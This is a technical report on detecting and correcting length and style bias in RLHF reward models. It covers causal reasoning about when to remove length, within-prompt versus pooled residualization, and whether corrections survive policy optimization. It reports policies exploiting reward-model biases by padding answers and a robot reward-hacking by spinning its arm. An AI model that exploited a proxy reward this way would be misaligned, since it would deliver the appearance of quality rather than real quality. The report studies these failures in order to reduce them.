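# Removing Length and Style Bias from Reward Models, and Whether the Correction Survives Policy Optimization

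## Reward models, nuisance features and the data behind a correction

A reward model is a learned function that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single score for how good the response is. Developers of language models use it in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of responses, the reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model then learns to produce responses that score well. The language model is called the policy because it defines a probability distribution over responses to each prompt. RLHF is now one part of a longer process called post-training. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) lists it alongside instruction tuning, which teaches a model to answer in the expected format, and reinforcement learning on tasks where a program can check the answer. RLHF mainly handles style and preferences that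 are hard to quantify.

A reward model's score only approximates true reward, the quality the designer wants. The two differ when the score depends on a nuisance feature, a measurable property of a response that should not by itself change its score. Length is the best-studied example. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) adds paragraph breaks, exclamation marks and the double asterisks that mark bold type to the list of nuisance features, all of which a short script can count. A common remedy, residualization, estimates from a dataset how the score varies with the feature and subtracts the estimated effect. Training a policy against the corrected score then changes the responses, so the estimate may no longer hold.

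### Fitting a reward to comparisons

The training data consist of a prompt x, a response that people chose and a response that they rejected. Developers usually take a language model and add a small linear layer that turns its final internal state into a single score, r(x, y). To connect scores with choices they use the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952:

P(y₁ beats y₂ | x) = exp r(x, y₁) / [exp r(x, y₁) + exp r(x, y₂)] = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

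Here σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)). If two responses have equal scores, the formula gives each a 50% chance of winning. A lead of one point gives the higher-scoring response a 73% chance, and a lead of three gives it 95%. Fitting means adjusting the model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which is the same as minimizing the average of −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)).

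This formula uses only the difference between the scores of two responses to the same prompt. Adding five points to the score of every response to one prompt, and two points for another prompt, therefore changes no predicted choice. Preference data fix the reward only up to a shift f(x) that depends on the prompt. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) call two rewards equivalent when they differ by such a shift. They show that equivalent rewards give the same preference probabilities and lead to the same optimal policy under the usual training objective.

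It matters whether a bias is measured across prompts or within each prompt. Suppose one prompt asks for an essay and another for a date. Adding the same number of points to every answer to the essay prompt raises the pooled correlation between reward and length, which is calculated over all responses to all prompts. It doesn't change the within-prompt correlation, calculated among responses to the same prompt, or the policy that training would produce. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that a prompt-only shift can change the regression coefficients that a correction removes, but not the optimal policy. A correction fitted on pooled data may therefore target a correlation that has no influence on training.

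### How a policy uses the reward

The rest of this report uses an invented example. The prompt is "Why does bread rise?", and it has a 40-word answer and a 200-word answer that a baker would judge equally good. The starting policy, which is the model before training, gives the short answer 80% of the time and the long one 20%. The reward model scores the long answer one point higher.

Best-of-N selection is the simplest way to use a reward model, and it leaves the policy unchanged. It samples N responses to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest score. If each response has a 20% chance of being long and the reward model always scores long responses above short ones, then with N = 8 the user sees a long response 1 − 0.8⁸ ≈ 83% of the time.

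Training changes the policy itself. The standard objective is to maximize

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

where π is the policy in training and π₀ the starting policy. The KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another, and β sets the price of moving. Rafailov and colleagues give a reason for this KL penalty that matters here: it keeps the policy near the distribution on which the reward model is accurate.

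Two algorithms dominate the reinforcement-learning route. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) samples responses, scores them and shifts probability toward those that score higher than a second network, the value model, predicted. It subtracts the KL penalty from the reward at each token. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which drops the value model. GRPO samples several responses to the same prompt and compares each score with the group's average. A shift in reward that depends only on the prompt changes each score and the average equally, so it cancels. GRPO also puts the KL term directly in the loss, a difference from PPO that *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) spells out.

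Direct preference optimization (DPO) needs no separate reward model and no sampling during training. Rafailov and colleagues observed that a policy defines an implicit reward, β log[π(y | x)/π₀(y | x)], up to a term that depends only on the prompt. DPO substitutes this expression into the Bradley–Terry formula and fits the policy to the preference pairs.

The observation comes from the exact solution of the objective above:

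π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

The optimal policy's probability for a response is the starting policy's probability multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward, then rescaled. Z(x) does this rescaling so that the probabilities for each prompt sum to one. PPO and GRPO only approach this optimum in practice, but it shows the direction in which they push the policy.

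For the bread prompt with β = 0.5, the one-point lead multiplies the odds of the long answer by exp(2), about 7.4, which raises its share from 20% to 65%. With β = 0.25, its share rises to 93%. The two answers are equally good, so the whole increase is bias in both cases. Doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β, so the policy depends on the size of a score gap as well as its direction.

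### Length bias in older and newer reward models

In the classic study, *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models with PPO in three settings: open-ended questions with human preferences (WebGPT), technical questions with forum upvotes (Stack), and dialogue with synthetic preferences (RLCD). On WebGPT, the mean response grew from 100 to 230 tokens (the word pieces that language models read and write).

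To find out how much of the gain in reward came from length, "A Long Way to Go" sorted responses into 20-token length bins and compared scores before and after training within each bin. The share of the gain that remained within bins was only 2% on WebGPT, 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack. The WebGPT figure needs some caution because responses before and after training hardly overlapped in length. In a run with a stronger KL penalty, which held the mean length to 120 tokens, the share was still only 15%.

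Singhal and colleagues then replaced the reward model with a reward based only on closeness to a target length. Simulated annotators, which are language models standing in for people, preferred the resulting WebGPT policy to the starting one 56% of the time, compared with 58% for the policy trained on the real reward model. Taking the longest of eight samples from the starting policy gave even longer answers (141 tokens against 118) but won only 48% of comparisons, so a simple preference for long answers doesn't explain the result. Length-only training also changed something besides length. The researchers suspect this is due to the KL penalty, which discourages the policy from filling the space with repetition.

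The preference data favored longer responses only mildly, but the resulting reward scores correlated strongly with length. The longer response was preferred in 55.7% of WebGPT pairs, 59.6% of Stack pairs and 63.1% of RLCD pairs. Among eight responses to the same prompt, the correlation between reward and length averaged 0.72 for WebGPT, 0.55 for Stack and 0.67 for RLCD.

All of this concerns models from 2023. Developers have since curated preference data to remove the bias toward long answers, and Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested the effect in *One Bias After Another*. On grade-school math problems, they compared an incorrect solution (184 words on average) with a correct one, first in a concise version (171 words) and then in a wordy rewrite (477 words). A reward model unaffected by length should rank the correct solution above the incorrect one equally often in both versions.

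| Reward model | Correct answer concise | Correct answer wordy |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (2023) | 49.5% | 83.7% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% |

DeBERTa, the oldest of the five, shows the familiar bias toward longer answers, performing at chance until the correct answer gets longer. The four newer models are biased against longer answers. A 477-word solution to a schoolbook problem may deserve a lower score than a concise one, but it probably shouldn't score below a wrong answer.

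This reversal does not hold on every dataset. On RewardBench 2, a broad benchmark of safety, reasoning and chat, Fein and colleagues found a positive pooled rank correlation between reward and length for both Skywork-Llama-8B (0.267) and DeBERTa (0.611). Some of this correlation may be justified, since longer answers can be better, and pooling also mixes in differences between prompts. Still, Skywork-Llama-8B gives longer responses lower scores on one dataset and higher scores on another, so its length bias depends on the data used to measure it.

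The older bias toward longer responses also persists. *BiasReducer* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) collected pairs from a public chatbot arena in which people had preferred the shorter response and that response had no more formatting than the other. Five reward models agreed with the human preference on only 32.8% of these pairs on average, below the 50% expected by chance. The best model agreed on 50.7% and the worst on 20.3%. Some of the votes are surely mistakes, which would lower even a perfect model's score, but mistakes alone would not easily explain a thirty-point spread between models judging the same pairs.

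Liu and colleagues also trained policies with GRPO against the worst scorer of the five, Mistral-7B. The answers of one policy, Qwen3-4B, grew by about a fifth, from 274 to 331 words. An AI judge rated their quality almost the same (4.24 before and 4.29 after, on a ten-point scale) but found clearly more unnecessary verbosity. Singhal and colleagues had seen length more than double on WebGPT. A less biased reward model than Mistral-7B might have produced less growth.

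Style biases extend beyond length and formatting. When Fein and colleagues put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of correct answers, reward models ranked them above wrong ones less often, by 22.6 percentage points on average. They also found that scores rise or fall with a response's resemblance to the writing of particular language models. These correlations average about 0.1 in size but reach 0.2 to 0.4 for individual models.

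### Reference data, starting policy and trained policy

A correction involves three distributions of prompts and responses. The first is the reference data, on which someone estimates the link between reward and feature and removes it. Lamparth and colleagues call this the audit distribution. The second is the starting policy's distribution of responses. Many papers call the starting policy the "reference policy", so readers easily confuse its distribution with the reference data, but the two coincide only if the designer samples the reference data from the starting policy. The third is the policy-induced distribution, which consists of the prompts and the trained policy's responses to them, so it doesn't exist until after training.

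Experiments by Singhal and colleagues show how much the three can differ. The preference pairs in the first column are an obvious choice of reference data because anyone who has fitted a reward model already has them.

| Mean response length in tokens | Preference data | Starting policy | Policy after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 169 | 100 | 230 |
| Stack | 236 | 203 | 257 |
| RLCD | 45 | 59 | 94 |

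In every setting, the trained policy's responses are longer on average than those in either distribution available before training. These runs used uncorrected rewards. A corrected reward should push the policy less toward length, but it will still change the policy's responses in some way, because that is the purpose of training.

In *Loose lips sink ships*, Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023) documented length bias on 4,000 responses from a starting policy. They warned that a reward model relying on a shortcut can look nearly perfect on held-out test data and then fail when PPO shifts the distribution. The warning applies equally to a correction, because it is also fitted to data.

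For example, suppose the reference data for the bread prompt contains the 40-word and 200-word answers in equal numbers. The reward model scores the longer answer one point higher, so the correction subtracts one point per 160 extra words. Both answers now score the same, and the correlation between reward and length on the reference data is exactly zero. But suppose the starting policy also gives a 400-word answer 1% of the time, and the reward model scores it three points above the short one. The correction subtracts 2.25 points, which leaves a lead of 0.75. With β = 0.5, the optimal policy gives the 400-word answer a little over 4% of the time, and reward again rises with length among its responses. If the reward model had scored the 400-word answer the same as the 200-word one, the correction would have put it 1.25 points below the short answer, creating a bias against length.

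Lamparth and colleagues make the general point that a reward's dependence on a feature, as measured by regression, is a property of the reward and the data together. Subtracting that dependence makes it zero on the reference data by construction, but generally not on the trained policy's responses. The policy may also come to rely on a different nuisance feature, which is the result their title, *Reward Bias Substitution*, refers to. A correction that makes the reward's correlation with length zero on the reference data therefore leaves two questions open. What is that correlation on the responses of a policy trained to maximize the corrected reward? Are those responses better by the true reward than the ones an uncorrected reward would have produced?

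## Deciding whether length or style should be removed at all

Longer responses can score higher for several reasons, and subtracting the effect of length is right for only some of them. A designer has to decide which reasons apply before fitting a correction. The usual tool for this is a causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effect.

### Three graphs behind one correlation

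The prompt can confound the relationship between length and reward. Hard prompts get long answers, and a reward model may also give higher scores to anything written for a hard prompt, even if length itself has no effect on the reward. Suppose some prompts ask for an essay and others ask for a date. Essays average 400 words and score 3, answers about dates average 20 words and score 1, and length makes no difference within either group. A regression of reward on length across both groups would find roughly half a point per 100 words. Subtracting that would put a 500-word essay half a point below an equally good 400-word one, so the correction would create a length penalty in a reward that had no length bias. Comparing only responses to the same prompt avoids this.

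Other common causes vary between responses to the same prompt. *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) simulates a hidden variable that raises both content quality and length, while preference depends on content alone. An ordinary fit gives length a positive weight, so padding raises the score. Another method first adjusts both the preference and the measure of content to remove whatever length predicts, which brings length's weight back to about zero.

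That method requires a measure of content, and regressing the reward on length alone does not use one. Suppose content and length each equal the hidden variable plus independent noise, where the hidden variable and both noise terms have variance one, and the reward is exactly twice the content. The reward does not depend directly on length, but regressing it on length still gives a slope of one, so the "corrected" reward becomes twice the content minus the length.

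A mediator lies on the path from a cause to its effect. If a user asks for sourdough instructions in 300 words instead of 50, the answer has room for a feeding schedule, which people like. Here content is the mediator, because length affects content and content affects preference. Content can also affect length, since a writer with more to say needs more words. Subtracting the length slope removes credit for the feeding schedule, which the designer presumably wanted to reward.

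Finally, annotators may prefer length itself, which is a direct arrow from length to preference in the causal diagram. For example, someone who skims two answers may take the longer one as a sign of effort. Here subtraction removes only that preference. A preference for long bedtime stories is not obviously a mistake, so whether to remove it depends on what the designer counts as quality.

Real preference data probably mix all of these. Lamparth and colleagues describe length as contributing to quality both directly, by making an answer comprehensive, and indirectly, through hedging and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear).

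### Total effects, direct effects and colliders

Two definitions make the choice more precise. Write do(·) for a value that someone sets, as opposed to one they merely observe. The total effect of length on the reward r is

E[r | do(length = long)] − E[r | do(length = short)]

and it includes every change that follows from writing more, such as extra content. The controlled direct effect holds content at some fixed value c:

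E[r | do(length = long, content = c)] − E[r | do(length = short, content = c)]

Asking a writer for a longer answer measures the total effect of length, while padding an existing answer with repetition measures the controlled direct effect. A typical correction subtracts a regression slope, which generally equals neither effect because it also reflects common causes.

Two papers use the same terms with a different starting point. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi et al., 2024) treats the model that wrote the answer as the cause and length as an "undesirable mediator". Its length-controlled win rate estimates how often a judge would prefer the model's answers if they were as long as the baseline's. *CoLD* (2025) deals with reward models that score the steps of a mathematical solution. It splits the total effect into a path from correctness and a path from length, then sets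 length to a fixed reference value so that only correctness counts. In both papers, the researchers decided when they drew the causal graph that length's contribution was unwanted, and their calculations can't test whether that decision was right.

The choice of other variables in the regression also matters. Dubois and colleagues include the difficulty of each instruction. The model being evaluated does not cause that difficulty, so including it makes the estimate more precise without biasing it. Conditioning on a collider, a variable that two others both cause, does bias the estimate.

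Annotators' choice of a response is a collider if both length and quality affect it. Suppose annotators favor longer responses, and length and quality are unrelated among all responses. A short response then needs higher quality to be chosen than a long one does. This makes length and quality negatively correlated among the chosen responses, so a designer who looks only at those could conclude that long responses deserve lower scores.

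*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) reports that standard reward models gave longer responses clearly lower scores on mathematical reasoning, but the comparison covered only chosen responses. The penalty may well be real, since Fein and colleagues found one on schoolbook problems with a better-controlled test. Including only chosen responses could still have exaggerated it, as could the fact that harder problems need longer solutions.

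### Why preference data cannot identify the graph

Suppose that in every recorded pair, the longer answer also has more relevant content, with each difference counted as one unit, and that the reward is a · content + b · length. If the longer answer wins 73% of the time, the Bradley–Terry formula gives a + b = 1 but doesn't determine a and b separately. People who care only about content (a = 1, b = 0) and people who care only about length (a = 0, b = 1) make the same choices, so more pairs of this kind can't distinguish them. The two rewards differ only on answers that are missing from the data, such as one with an extra unit of padding, which adds a point if people care only about length and nothing if they care only about content.

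Length and content don't vary together perfectly in real response pairs, but datasets don't record content as a variable, so a regression can't hold it fixed. Kim, Oh and Lee (2025) argue in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF through a Causal Lens* that comparing naturally occurring responses cannot isolate the effect of length, because a shorter response usually also says something different. They instead train on counterfactual pairs, written to change either length or content while preserving the other.

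Rewriting responses is also a way to measure bias. *RATE* (2024) estimated the effect of length on several high-ranking reward models, once from ordinary correlations and once from rewritten responses. The correlations gave much larger estimates, so a correction based on them would have removed far more than the effect of length itself. One of the models, from NCSOFT, was a revision of another, meant to reduce several biases, including length bias. The rewrites showed less improvement on length than the correlations did, and suggested that the revision may have introduced a penalty on complexity.

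High accuracy on held-out preferences doesn't settle whether to remove length or style either. Tien, He and colleagues (2022) ran an early experiment on simulated robots, for which they knew the true reward exactly (*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*). For each of three tasks, they fitted a reward to 52,326 preference pairs and then trained policies on it.

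| Task | Accuracy on test pairs | Success, learned reward | Success, true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding a patient | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

The learned rewards scored these failed policies above the successful ones, so the training algorithm did not cause the failures. In the reaching task, the robot folded its arm and spun. Joint speed had a slight positive correlation with reward in the training data, and spinning pushed the speed far beyond anything in those data. When the researchers removed joint angles and speeds from the reward model's input, performance improved drastically. If length also correlates with reward only slightly in the training data, and a policy can push it far beyond the lengths found there, a designer should remove it.

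Two other results from the same experiments show that removing features can fail to help or can do harm. In the feeding task, removing nuisance features did not help because the trouble came from the distance between spoon and mouth, which does matter. Most training examples approached the mouth from the front, so the reward model learned the signed distance, and the robot moved the spoon toward and even behind the patient's head. In another feeding experiment, Tien and colleagues hid the food from the reward model but left the spoon visible. Success fell from 97.3% to 4.0% because the robot spilled the food on the way to the mouth. A reward model that relies on length as its best sign of completeness could fail in a similar way if a correction removes length. Tien and colleagues also note that a feature can be causal in one context and not in another, which is true of length.

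### Evidence that some of the length is earned

Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, split response quality into desirability and information mass. Desirability covers properties that do not depend on length, such as correctness and consistency. Information mass is the amount of information in the response, which tends to grow with length. They estimate it with conditional entropy.

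In one experiment, GPT-4 answered 805 instructions in different ways and also judged the answers. An answer repeated three times was three times as long but contained no new information, and it lost to the original more often than it won. Answers full of broad, unrelated details lost too, so this judge, at least, did not simply reward extra words. Asking for detail raised both information mass and the win rate, and asking for concise answers lowered both.

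Human evaluators also preferred the detailed answers to the originals 61.6% of the time, but preferred the concise answers to the originals only 10.8% of the time. When Hu and colleagues matched the comparison answers for length, these rates became 56.0% and 29.6%. The gap shrank, but answers of similar length also have similar room for information, so the matching can't show whether people valued the length or the information. The repeated answers are better evidence on this, but the human evaluation did not include them.

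On average, ten reward models scored the detailed answers highest and the concise ones lowest, which Hu and colleagues read as length bias. Human evaluators preferred the answers in the same order, so the order alone is weak evidence of bias. Better evidence would be a reward gap larger than the difference in quality justifies.

Longer answers also stop helping past a certain length. When GPT-4 was asked for answers in set length ranges, its win rate against its own standard answers rose from 20.7% at an average of 146 words to 71.2% at 708 words, then fell to 67.0% at 913. A correction that subtracts the same amount per word at every length does not fit this pattern.

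### Adjusting length differently for different prompts

Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, argue that the right role for length depends on the prompt. Someone who asks for an explanation suitable for a five-year-old may want a full one, while someone who asks what makes garlic spicy wants the answer. Their reward model has three small output layers on top of a shared language model, and it computes

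r(x, y) = q(x, y) + w(x) · ℓ(x, y)

Training pushes the quality score q toward zero correlation with length and the length score ℓ toward high correlation with it. Another loss term keeps the weights of the two layers that produce these scores orthogonal, so that they pick up different information. The last layer takes only the prompt x as input and learns w(x), how much length should count for that prompt.

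They used WebGPT questions to compare this adaptive method with two methods that treat every prompt alike. One balances the training data by length. The other, ODIN, learns separate quality and length scores and discards the length score.

| Reward model | Overall accuracy | Errors where people chose the longer answer | Errors where people chose the shorter answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 62.2% | 19.5% | 64.2% |
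| Balanced data | 59.1% | 44.3% | 37.2% |
| ODIN | 57.9% | 45.1% | 39.1% |
| Adaptive | 63.2% | 30.5% | 46.6% |

The uniform methods more than doubled the errors in the column for longer answers, which Bu and colleagues call "length-sensitive" data. That label is misleading because they sorted pairs by whether the chosen answer was longer, not by whether the prompt needed a long answer. A rule that always picks the longer response would make no errors in that column and get every pair wrong in the next one. Any method that weakens the influence of length will therefore tend to do worse in the first column and better in the second, even if all of that influence was bias.

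The drop in overall accuracy is better evidence, but it is still imperfect because the test labels come from the same kind of annotators as the training labels. If these annotators wrongly prefer longer responses, a correct reward model will match their labels less often than a biased one and look less accurate.

Among policies trained with PPO, GPT-4o preferred the adaptive policy to the uncorrected one in 37% of comparisons and the uncorrected one in 28%, with the rest tied. The policy from balanced data won 25% and lost 45%. Its answers averaged only 125 tokens, compared with 198 for the starting policy, 228 for the adaptive policy and 261 for the uncorrected one. GPT-4o may also favor longer answers, but that can't explain why it preferred the adaptive policy's shorter answers to the uncorrected policy's.

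The adaptive method was more accurate than both uniform methods in every test, but not always more accurate than the uncorrected model. It was slightly less accurate than no correction on technical questions from Stack (59.1% against 60.7%) and with two other base models. The method is also limited because w(x) is learned from the same preference labels. If annotators are too easily impressed by long legal answers, the model will learn that length matters for legal questions.

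### One slope, two decisions

Suppose the prompt "When did the Berlin Wall fall?" has a 10-word answer and a 110-word answer that adds unrequested background. A second prompt, "How do I make a sourdough starter?", has a 150-word answer and a 250-word answer that adds the feeding schedule and how to tell when the starter is ready. The reward model scores the longer answer one point higher in both cases, so its length slope is one point per 100 words for both prompts. The true reward of the long Berlin answer is half a point lower than that of the short one, because the reader has to search for the date, while the true reward of the long sourdough answer is one point higher than that of the short one.

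As in the bread example with β = 0.5, training on the uncorrected reward raises the long answer's share on each question from 20% to 65%. Subtracting one point per 100 words makes the scores equal and returns both shares to 20%. The correction raises average true reward by 0.22 on the Berlin question and lowers it by 0.45 on the sourdough question. It improves the overall average only if questions like the Berlin one make up more than two thirds of the prompts.

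Subtracting half as much doesn't solve this. Both long answers then appear about 40% of the time, which gains 0.12 on one prompt and loses 0.24 on the other, so the break-even point stays at two thirds. Lamparth and colleagues make the corresponding distinction for overcorrection, where a correction lowers true reward without shifting another nuisance feature. A smaller coefficient fixes the problem if the original was merely too large, but generally not if the correction removes something informative.

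An editor could tell the two cases apart by cutting everything the reader doesn't need from each long answer. The Berlin answer would shrink to ten words, and the sourdough answer would hardly shrink.

### When to remove, keep or split

The editor's test suggests three measurements to make before correcting anything. The first is the slope of score against length among responses to the same prompt, including its sign, fitted separately for each broad type of prompt. In one test by Fein and colleagues, a length correction raised the scores that a reward model gave to long answers, because its developers had already trained it against length bias. The rank correlation between reward and length rose from 0.369 to 0.441. The second measurement is how far the score moves when responses are padded or trimmed without changing their content. The third is whether careful human readers judge the longer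 natural answers to be better. An AI judge is a poor substitute for these readers if it may share the bias.

| Finding | Decision |
|---|---|
| Reward rises with length across prompts but not within them | Keep the reward as it is |
| Padding raises the score, and readers don't find longer answers better | Remove the length effect |
| Padding barely moves the score, and readers find longer answers better | Keep the length effect |
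| Padding raises the score, and readers also find longer answers better | Remove only the amount that padding adds |
| The findings differ between types of prompt | Decide separately for each type |

Deciding separately for each kind of prompt requires a reliable way to sort prompts. Without one, the designer must weigh gains against losses over the expected mix of prompts, as in the sourdough example. The findings also have been shown only for the kinds of prompts and responses tested. Whether they carry over to others (their transportability) depends on the choice of reference data.

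The same tests work for style. If removing exclamation marks from an answer lowers its score, that effect is a good candidate for correction, because the content hasn't changed. Numbered steps may help someone follow a recipe but add nothing to a one-line fact. Hedges need the most care. "I'm not entirely sure" is useful to the reader if answers that begin this way are wrong more often, and a correction that removes the phrase's effect on the reward would also remove the incentive to include a justified warning.

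## Subtracting the feature from a trained reward model

The easiest way to remove a length effect from a trained reward model is residualization, which doesn't change the model's weights. It takes only a few lines of code, but some implementation choices can reverse the effect of the correction. The most important choice is whether to compare responses to the same prompt or responses across all prompts.

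### Slope times feature

Let z be the feature, such as length in hundreds of tokens, and r the reward. Linear residualization measures z for every response in the reference data, fits the straight line r ≈ a + b·z by least squares, and replaces the reward with r′ = r − b·z. The least-squares slope is b = Cov(r, z)/Var(z), so the new reward has zero covariance with the feature:

Cov(r′, z) = Cov(r, z) − b · Var(z)

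= Cov(r, z) − Cov(r, z) = 0

The proof doesn't assume that the relationship is linear or that length causes anything. It works for any dataset in which length varies, as long as the slope was estimated on that same dataset.

With several features, z and b become vectors, and b = Var(z)⁻¹ Cov(z, r), where Var(z) is the covariance matrix of the features. The same two-line derivation shows that subtracting b·z makes the remainder uncorrelated with every feature. A designer who wants to remove only one feature has to choose between two slopes.

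For example, suppose that length and the number of bold phrases each have variance one, that their correlation is 0.5, and that the reward is length + 2 · bold. Regressing the reward on length alone gives a slope of 2, which includes part of the effect of bold phrases because longer responses tend to have more of them. Regressing on both features gives length a slope of 1. Subtracting 2 · length makes the reward uncorrelated with length, but among responses with equally many bold phrases, each additional unit of length now lowers the reward by one point. Subtracting 1 · length instead leaves the reward unaffected by length among those responses. The reward still rises with length overall, because longer responses tend to have more bold phrases.

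Lamparth and colleagues use the slope for length from the joint regression. They prove that subtracting it sets length's coefficient to zero on the reference data and leaves the other coefficients unchanged. This suits a designer who regards bold type as useful structure, but one who considers both length and bold type nuisances would need to subtract both.

Regressing length on the other features leaves a residual, the part of length that they don't predict. By the Frisch–Waugh–Lovell theorem, the slope from regressing the reward on this residual equals length's coefficient in the joint regression. In the example, the residual is length − 0.5 · bold. Its variance and its covariance with the reward are both 0.75, so the slope is 1, as before.

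*A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) stresses that residualizing length is crucial, while residualizing the reward is optional. A designer could easily do the reverse, subtracting the effect of bold type from the reward and then regressing the remainder on raw length. In the example, this gives the wrong slope, 0.75.

*Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) traces the theorem's name to papers by Frisch and Waugh in 1933 and Lovell in 1963. *The Frisch–Waugh–Lovell Theorem for Standard Errors* (2020) dates the result back to Yule in 1907 and notes that it is pure linear algebra and assumes nothing about how the data arose. The theorem therefore can't show whether a slope reflects bias or quality.

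### Pooled or within-prompt fitting

The theorem also applies when the regression gives each prompt its own intercept, rather than one intercept for all prompts as in a pooled fit. The part of length that the intercepts don't predict is then a response's length minus the average length for its prompt. The coefficient on length is therefore the within-prompt slope, which depends only on comparisons between responses to the same prompt.

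The table shows two prompts with three responses each. Length is in hundreds of tokens.

| Prompt | Length | Reward | After pooled correction | After within-prompt correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 5 | 4.29 | 6 |
| A | 2 | 4 | 2.57 | 6 |
| A | 3 | 3 | 0.86 | 6 |
| B | 5 | 9 | 5.43 | 14 |
| B | 6 | 8 | 3.71 | 14 |
| B | 7 | 7 | 2.00 | 14 |

Within each prompt, every extra hundred tokens lowers the score by one point, so both slopes are −1. But prompt B has longer responses and higher scores, so the pooled slope is 20/28, or +0.71. A pooled correction subtracts 0.71 points per hundred tokens from a reward that already penalizes length, and the within-prompt slope falls to −1.71.

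Suppose the starting policy gives the three answers to prompt A equally often, for an average of 200 tokens, and β = 1. The optimal policy averages 142 tokens under the uncorrected reward and 120 after the pooled correction. The within-prompt correction adds one point per hundred tokens, so all three answers score the same and the average stays at 200.

A pooled check would nevertheless favor the wrong correction. The pooled correlation between reward and length is 0.71 before any correction, exactly zero after the pooled correction, and 0.93 after the within-prompt correction. Yet only the within-prompt correction prevents the policy from increasing its reward by changing the length of its responses.

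The pooled slope is a weighted average of the within-prompt slope and the slope between prompt averages (+1 here). The weights are the shares of length variation within prompts (one seventh) and between prompts (six sevenths). Lamparth and colleagues give the general version for several features. They suggest computing both the pooled and within-prompt slopes, because a large pooled slope with a small within-prompt slope indicates differences between prompts that have no effect on training.

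Real reward models do score responses to some prompts higher on average than responses to others. *Poolwise* (2026) measured how well the prompt alone predicts the average reward of its responses, for six reward models on HelpSteer2, a dataset with human ratings. The prompt's length and number of conversational turns explained between 1% and 24% of the variance in these averages, and a numerical summary of its text explained between 7% and 31%. A pooled fit can therefore pick up differences between prompts as well as length bias, though these figures don't show whether that makes the length slope too high or too low.

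The within-prompt slope is therefore the right one for training a policy. Estimating it requires at least two responses of different lengths to the same prompt, which preference data provide. For pairs, the slope is the sum of (reward difference × length difference) divided by the sum of squared length differences. Prompts whose responses differ most in length influence the slope most.

A pooled fit also needs an intercept, even though the correction doesn't subtract it. In the example, forcing the line through the origin gives a slope of 1.32, and subtracting that leaves a pooled slope of −0.61. Lamparth and colleagues' formula has no intercept unless the designer adds a constant feature or centers the features first.

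### A curve instead of a line

A straight line can fit length bias poorly. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025) found in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* that reward rose steeply with length for short responses, leveled off for longer ones and sometimes dipped slightly for the longest.

Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, subtract from the reward a curve that estimates its length bias. They treat the reward as the sum of a true reward and a bias that depends only on length, measured in characters. Their central assumption is that the expected true reward is the same at every length. The average reward at each length then equals the bias, up to a constant. They also assume that the bias changes gradually with length and that the data contain enough responses of similar length to estimate it.

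Their simpler method averages the rewards of all responses within a fixed distance of a given length. Their main one is locally weighted regression (LOWESS), which works as follows for each response:

1. Find the responses closest to it in length, using a set fraction of the dataset, such as a third.
2. Weight each neighbor by (1 − (d/D)³)³, where d is its distance in length and D is the distance to the farthest neighbor. A neighbor halfway to the edge gets a weight of 0.67.
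3. Fit a straight line to the weighted neighbors and read off its value at the response's own length.
4. Reduce the weight of responses whose rewards lie far from the fitted curve, ignore those more than six times the median distance away, and fit again. The default is three rounds.
5. Subtract the final fitted value from the reward.

The method needs no labels or retraining, and correcting 300,000 scores took 30 seconds on a single processor.

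Huang and colleagues applied this correction to 33 reward models on RewardBench, the predecessor of RewardBench 2. The average absolute rank correlation between reward and length fell from 0.293 to 0.023. A fixed penalty of 0.001 points per character reduced it only to 0.209. The near-zero figure was to be expected, because they fitted each curve on the same 5,970 responses they corrected.

The average RewardBench score rose by 2.93 points, and by 3.11 when Huang and colleagues applied the fixed penalty first. Five models lost accuracy with the curve alone, by about a point at worst. But a length correction has an advantage on RewardBench, because always choosing the shorter response gets 60% of its pairs right, and 90% in its "Chat Hard" section. When Huang and colleagues multiplied the fitted curve by a constant γ, the best average score came at γ = 1.4, where the correction overshoots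 and penalizes length. On this benchmark, at least, quality does vary with length, contrary to the method's central assumption. They acknowledge that the assumption can fail for particular kinds of prompts, such as requests for concise answers, and offer γ as a way to adjust for it.

Their training experiment is stronger evidence. For each of about 60,000 prompts, they sampled five responses from the starting policy, scored them, corrected the scores, and used the highest- and lowest-scoring responses as a preference pair for DPO. The win rates below are from length-controlled AlpacaEval, so shorter answers alone should not explain the gains.

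| Starting policy and reward model | Win rate, uncorrected | Win rate, corrected | Mean characters, uncorrected | Mean characters, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, FsfairX | 41.8% | 51.4% | 2,404 | 1,867 |
| Llama-3-8B, GRM | 41.0% | 50.5% | 2,438 | 1,858 |
| Gemma-2-9B, FsfairX | 62.8% | 69.5% | 2,365 | 1,798 |
| Gemma-2-9B, GRM | 63.2% | 70.5% | 2,106 | 1,780 |

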